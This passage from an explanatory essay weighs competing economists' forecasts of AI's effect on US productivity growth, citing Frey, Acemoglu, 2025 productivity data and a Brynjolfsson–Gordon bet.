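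Either side can draw support from that comparison. Computers did eventually raise productivity growth, but not for long. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes that American output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed again. It was the only such burst since the 1970s. For Brynjolfsson's forecast to be right, AI would have to produce growth like that for a full decade.

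Acemoglu was still unconvinced in June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that current models do badly at much of what real jobs involve, such as reading a room or connecting ideas from distant fields. The second example looks weaker now, since AI systems have since produced original research, though that doesn't make them reliable in an office. He also acknowledged that productivity projections depend on how close we are to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He doubts that it is close, but if he is wrong, his small estimate of the share of tasks affected would be wrong too.

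In 2025, productivity grew about 1.3 percentage points faster than its recent average. If AI caused even a tenth of that increase, it added 0.13 points, more than twice the 0.05 a year that Acemoglu predicted. But nobody can detect an effect that small in figures that change by a quarter of a point when statisticians revise the number of jobs, and if Luck is right, AI may have contributed nothing.

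One year is too short to decide between them in any case. Brynjolfsson has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. McAfee says in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson has not yet claimed victory. The threshold is well below the forecast Brynjolfsson gave Parikh, so he could win the bet and still have been far too optimistic about AI.
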